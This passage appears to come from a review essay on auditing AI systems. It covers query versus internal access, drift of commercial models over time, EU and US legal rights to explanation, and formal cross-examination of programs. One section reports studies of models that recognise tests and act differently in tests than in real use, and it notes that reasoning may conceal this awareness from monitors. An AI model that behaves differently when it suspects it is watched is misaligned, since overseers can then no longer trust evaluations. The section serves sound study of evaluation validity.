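The evidence most clearly supports Casper and colleagues' argument for outside-the-box access. In the hidden-objective exercise, the training data let auditors rule out explanations that Team 4 could not. The evidence that reading internals helps is weaker, and CHIVE's results suggest that an auditor who already has the conversation may gain little from current tools for reading them.

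Some of their arguments are unaffected by these studies. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push a model towards a harmful output, and so find failures that they would almost never find by guessing. An auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Both methods are for finding out what a model can do at its worst, whereas CHIVE is for finding out why it did something in particular.

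Their argument about explaining behaviour needs more qualification. They imagine an auditor who worries that a model tells conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. Queries can only provide examples in which it doesn't. If no classifier could predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike.

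This is right, but a capable model will usually represent what the user has just said, so the reassuring result is unlikely. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses the information, as the moral signal's small effect shows. To find out, the auditor has to change the user's politics in the prompt, or the corresponding activity inside the model, and see whether the answer changes.

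Querying a model remains useful even when auditors can inspect its internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because queries show how the system would actually behave. Internal evidence of bias in a lending model matters to applicants only if the bias affects decisions on real applications, which auditors can test by submitting applications to the model.

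## Testing systems in use: recognised tests, changing models and legal access

An auditor who submits test applications to a lending model can draw conclusions about the bank's customers only by assuming that the model treats real applications the same way and that the bank will still be using the same model next month. Customers can rarely check for themselves, because the bank runs each application once and tells the applicant only the result.

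### Models that recognise a test

Test recognition is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Models sometimes reveal it in their written reasoning, as Gemini did when it suspected a puzzle in Google DeepMind's shutdown test. Such signs may be getting more common. In its November 2026 system card, a report on a model's safety and testing, OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

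Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of behavioural tests of alignment. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed some of the internal features that had become much more active during alignment training. When they suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more often. This suggests that recognising tests had been improving its behaviour, but suppressing those features may also have made the model worse at noticing harmful requests, which would have the same result.

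Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The models worked as agents on long tasks and had to respond to a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

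To look for the cause, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Telling them only that this was a test made no significant difference to the success rate. Telling them the test's real purpose moved the rate substantially, and telling them a false purpose moved it substantially in the opposite direction. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore affect the result more than whether it recognises the test.

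Both findings have other possible explanations. If the models had already recognised the tests, telling them they were being tested would have added nothing, which could have masked the statement's effect. Stating a test's real purpose also gives away much of the answer. A job candidate who hears that the next question is about honesty will probably answer it more honestly, but this doesn't show that any earlier dishonesty came from a wrong guess about the question.

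### Why a matched pair does not solve the problem

A matched pair controls for anything that affects both versions equally, which can include the model recognising that it is being tested. The comparison is then a sound experiment on how the model behaves in tests, but it may provide no evidence about how the model behaves in real use.

Suppose a lending model takes an input for a test with probability $r$, whichever version it receives. Let $e_T$ be the effect of the applicant's name when the model takes the application for a test, and $e_U$ the effect when it takes the application for real. The average effect is

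$$r\,e_T + (1-r)\,e_U.$$

Suppose applicants with foreign-sounding names lose 10 percentage points when the model takes the application for real and nothing when it takes it for a test. If the model recognises 95% of the auditor's applications as tests, the measured effect will be about 0.5 points, which a test with 1,000 pairs would probably miss. Adding more pairs would only make the estimate of that 0.5 more precise. If the model mistakes only 5% of real applications for tests, real applicants with foreign-sounding names lose 9.5 points on average. If the model recognised every test application, the results would contain no information about $e_U$.

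The factor under test can also affect whether a model recognises a test. Descriptions of famous résumé experiments are common in the text that models learn from, so a name like Lakisha Washington might make an application look like a test. Suppose a model approves 70% of the applications it takes for tests and 60% of the rest, whatever the name. If it takes half of the applications under one name for tests, and a tenth of those under another, it will approve 65% of the first group and 61% of the second. The name caused that 4-point gap, but the gap would shrink or vanish wherever the name didn't make an application look like a test.

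Testers usually check whether a model has recognised a test by searching its reasoning for remarks about tests. This method has never been conclusive, because models often leave out factors that influence them, and it may soon reveal less. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. Reasoning that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the model took the input to be real.

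### Borrowing inputs from real use

A model can treat tests differently from real use only if something about them differs, so the most direct remedy is to make test inputs the same as real ones. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes a way to do this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each one and lets the new model continue from there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour made this way, using internal traffic on its coding agent, Codex.

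A counterfactual tester could start from the same material and change one factor in each conversation. The edit might reveal that the conversation is a test, as when the software in an earlier experiment produced a Hindu loan applicant called Miguel Garcia. A useful check would be to compare how often the model mentions a test in edited and unedited conversations.

Agents are harder to test this way because their tasks depend on files, websites and other software, which testers have to simulate. A mistake in the simulation may make the test recognisable. The recorded conversations also contain the earlier model's replies, so the test may include situations that the new model's replies would never have led to, and leave out others that they would have.

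Models sometimes mistake real use for a test, for instance when a tool fails unexpectedly, so a realistic test should arouse suspicion about as often as real use does. Measuring that rate requires data from real use, which OpenAI acknowledges outside evaluators generally can't get because users' conversations are private. A bank or hospital, however, has its own records. It could send altered copies of incoming applications through the live system and discard the decisions on the copies. The model would have little except the edit itself to distinguish a copy from an original.

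Developers can also build tests from known failures. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests based on those incidents. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is relevant evidence for the generalisation claim, but the company introduced other safeguards at the same time, which may explain part of the improvement.

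### An audit that outlives its model

Even a perfectly realistic test describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. Most organisations access a commercial model by name through its provider, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how much this matters by running the same audit three times in 13 months, with 248,400 queries in total.

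The models acted as investors. Each one received a startup pitch and a profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. The name signalled the founder's sex and one of six origins. Half of the universities were elite, such as Oxford, and half were not, such as Sussex. Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, for a total of 5,400 queries per model for each pitch.

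In September 2025, the audit covered four models. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and DeepSeek's was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated version name. The prompts were identical, but the pattern of bias was significantly different. The extra money for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

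The obvious explanation is that OpenAI changed something behind the name GPT-4.1, but the evidence is indirect. In 2025, the audit software did not record which model had answered. Billing records support the identity of the other three models, but OpenAI's records no longer went back far enough, so Facchini's only evidence for GPT-4.1 was the code that sent the requests. The study therefore presents a change by OpenAI only as an interpretation. Whatever the cause, the 2025 figures no longer described the responses returned under that name in 2026.

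Facchini distinguishes two ways a model can change without its users doing anything. In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but delivers it differently, for example with a changed safety filter or default setting. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model. Google replaced a model during the study. On 8 October 2026, 24 days after the second audit had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

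The bias persisted as models were replaced. Every model in every round gave more money to founders from elite universities. In the last round, six models each judged six pitches, and this premium appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations, with all three exceptions coming from one model. The successors of the retired models had the premium too, but in a different size or form. In one case, it affected whether the model invested rather than how much. For three of the four providers, the old model's results were a year older than its successor's, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from anything else that changed in that year.

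Facchini chose this premium because it was large and common, and doesn't claim that it is unfair, since an investor might have good reasons to value an elite degree. Facchini developed the main hypotheses after the first two rounds, so those rounds support the theory less strongly than a test planned in advance would.

A change in the size of a disparity can matter even when its direction stays the same. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of one group and 41% of another. The ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. If its successor still selects 50% of the first group but only 39% of the second, the ratio is 0.78 and it fails. An auditor who knew only that both models favoured the first group could not have predicted the failure.

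Detecting such changes takes more data than detecting a bias. If one audit finds an effect of 3 points and the next finds 1 point, each with a margin of error of 2 points, the margin for the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}.$$

The apparent fall of 2 points could easily be chance, even though the first audit did detect a bias.

### Audit rules and the date on the evidence

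Current rules allow this problem. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use AI tools in hiring to have them independently audited for bias, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be assessed against its standards and then monitored in use. As Facchini points out, both laws regulate systems in general terms, while an audit can only measure the model that a name returns on a particular date.

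Monitoring could in principle catch a change, but the organisation that uses a model often can't see when the provider alters it, and the provider may give little warning. Facchini examined six firms' documents and found that they promised between zero and six months' notice, less than the year for which a New York audit counts. The firms can edit the documentation that contains these promises, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the firm had given less notice than it promised.

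Facchini proposes auditing a model again whenever it changes, rather than on fixed dates. Providers would have to announce changes and label every response with the version that produced it. Organisations that use the models would keep checking them between audits, and audits would cover whole classes of models instead of single ones.

The labels would expose a replacement like Google's, but they would reveal a new safety filter only if the provider counted it as a new version. A fixed set of matched pairs the organisation reruns every week could catch either change if it was large enough. Auditing a class of models makes sense for a bias they all share, as they seem to share the preference for elite universities. It wouldn't find a flaw peculiar to one model, such as a habit of counting the phrase "missed payment". An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines avoids the difficulty,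 because only it can change the model.

### A right to know what would have changed the result

People often have little access to the systems used to make decisions about them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how the rating had been reached, the firm gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. Her case reached the EU's highest court, which had to decide what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitled her to know.

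In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the applicant had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a national court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the outcome.

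This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, when they argued for telling a rejected borrower what income would have been enough. But the Court of Justice offers it only as one option that a national court could accept. The ruling doesn't entitle anyone to choose which data to vary or to run the system themselves. A firm could truthfully report that a higher income would have changed the result and omit that a different address would have too.

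The word "actually" in the ruling sets a stricter standard than Babic and colleagues think necessary. They would accept good reasons for a decision even if those reasons played no part in producing it, whereas the ruling requires an account of how the firm really used the person's data. A statement of how varying the data would change the result can meet part of this requirement, because it is a factual claim that someone with access to the system can check. It can't identify the full procedure, since different procedures can respond to the same variations in the same way. A firm that uses a language model would also have to run the altered inputs through it, because models are poor at predicting what would change their own answers.

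Much of the Austrian dispute was about how the woman could check that the firm's explanation was accurate. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought she should also receive a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The firm replied that its methods were trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a firm making this claim must give the contested information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A country can't settle the matter in advance with a general rule that protects trade secrets, as Austrian law did.

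### Letting people submit altered inputs

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that even a clear explanation is not enough to contest a decision. A woman who learns that a lender refused her because of a short credit history and high debts still can't check whether the system read her record correctly or whether a different record would have changed the outcome. Stewart proposes a right of "counterfactual interrogation", which would let the woman submit altered versions of her application, see the results and use them in an appeal. The lender would not have to disclose anything about the system's internals.

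To find out where challenges to automated decisions fail, Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. The table shows the outcomes of the 120 finished cases, grouped by how much evidence about the system the claimants could obtain.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full** | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| **Partial** | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| **None** | 1 | 10 | 9% |

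All six claims that failed despite full access were against online platforms, which US law shields from many kinds of liability. So evidence helps only if the law allows the claim. In one successful case, a US regulator obtained $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup after patterns in its hiring decisions showed that its software was filtering out older applicants.

The difference between 9% and 97% is weak evidence of what a right to test would achieve. Stewart says the figures almost certainly reflect which cases people bring, and presents them as a diagnosis rather than proof of cause. Stewart also classified every case alone. Borderline cases counted as having partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. Claimants with a specific complaint are more likely to win anyway, so this rule would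 widen the gap between the groups.

The proposal would work best for systems that always give the same score to the same input. If a lender requires a score of 0.80 and the applicant got 0.73, one altered application can show whether correcting her debt figure would have raised her score enough. With a language model whose answers vary at random, she might need thousands of runs, and she would have to vary several things together in case one masks the effect of another. She would also need to test the version of the model that refused her, because if the provider has since replaced it, her results would describe a different system.

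Lenders would object that people could use the right to search for false details that get an application approved, and that competitors could use it to copy the system. The second worry is realistic, because Liu and Yang's auditor closely reproduced two medical models from queries alone. Limiting the number of queries would protect the lender but weaken the test. Stewart suggests that in high-risk areas, licensed representatives should run the queries on people's behalf. This might ease the conflict, because a representative could run many queries without passing on everything they learned.

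In the United States, credit reporting law already requires companies to disclose adverse decisions and provide a way to dispute them, and regulators use testing to enforce the Fair Housing Act. Stewart would add the new right to schemes like these where they exist, but accepts that other areas would need new legislation or a new interpretation of existing laws.

### Cross-examining a program

An investigator who has a program's code can ask counterfactual questions about whole families of situations at once. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this, modelled on questioning a witness in court. In its main example, a self-driving car enters a junction without the right of way because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car drives straight on and they crash. The self-driving car's controller is liable, but how severely may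 depend on whether the car was driving reasonably, was indifferent to the risk or was looking for a chance to crash, and two questions are enough to distinguish these cases.

| Kind of driver | Might a different turn signal have made it stay where it was? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable** | Yes | No |
| **Impatient** | No | No |
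| **Looking for a crash** | No | Yes |

A car that waits although it could safely go first may be luring the other driver into its path.

The questions differ in logical form. Let $S$ be the set of situations that a question covers and $A(s)$ what the car does in situation $s$. A "might" question asks whether the car does something in at least one of them, and a "would" question asks whether it does so in all of them:

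$$\exists s \in S:\ A(s)=\text{stay}, \qquad \forall s \in S:\ A(s)=\text{wait}.$$

The software translates the program into a logical formula, and a solver looks for a situation in $S$ that settles the question. The investigator could ask, for instance, about every position of the other car within a range, instead of only the position in the car's log. If no such situation exists, the solver can prove it.

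A tester with only black-box access can get half of these answers. One run in which the car waits proves that it might have waited, and one run in which it drives on disproves that it would always have waited. But to prove that the car would always have waited, or never would have, the tester would have to try every situation in $S$.

The method also covers the software around a model. In another example from Judson and colleagues, a system misjudges a patient's health risk because other code uses a sound decision model incorrectly. An auditor who tested only the model would miss this error.

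Judson and colleagues point out that a trial can't replay a person's thoughts, so courts infer purpose from whether the person acted consistently with it. They apply the same standard to the car and don't claim to discover what its program intends. That standard may be enough to decide how liable the car's controller is, but it doesn't settle claims about the controller's reasoning. The method also takes much more computing than ordinary testing. Judson and colleagues demonstrated it on a simulated car and a decision tree, and a language model with billions of weights would be far harder to analyse this way.
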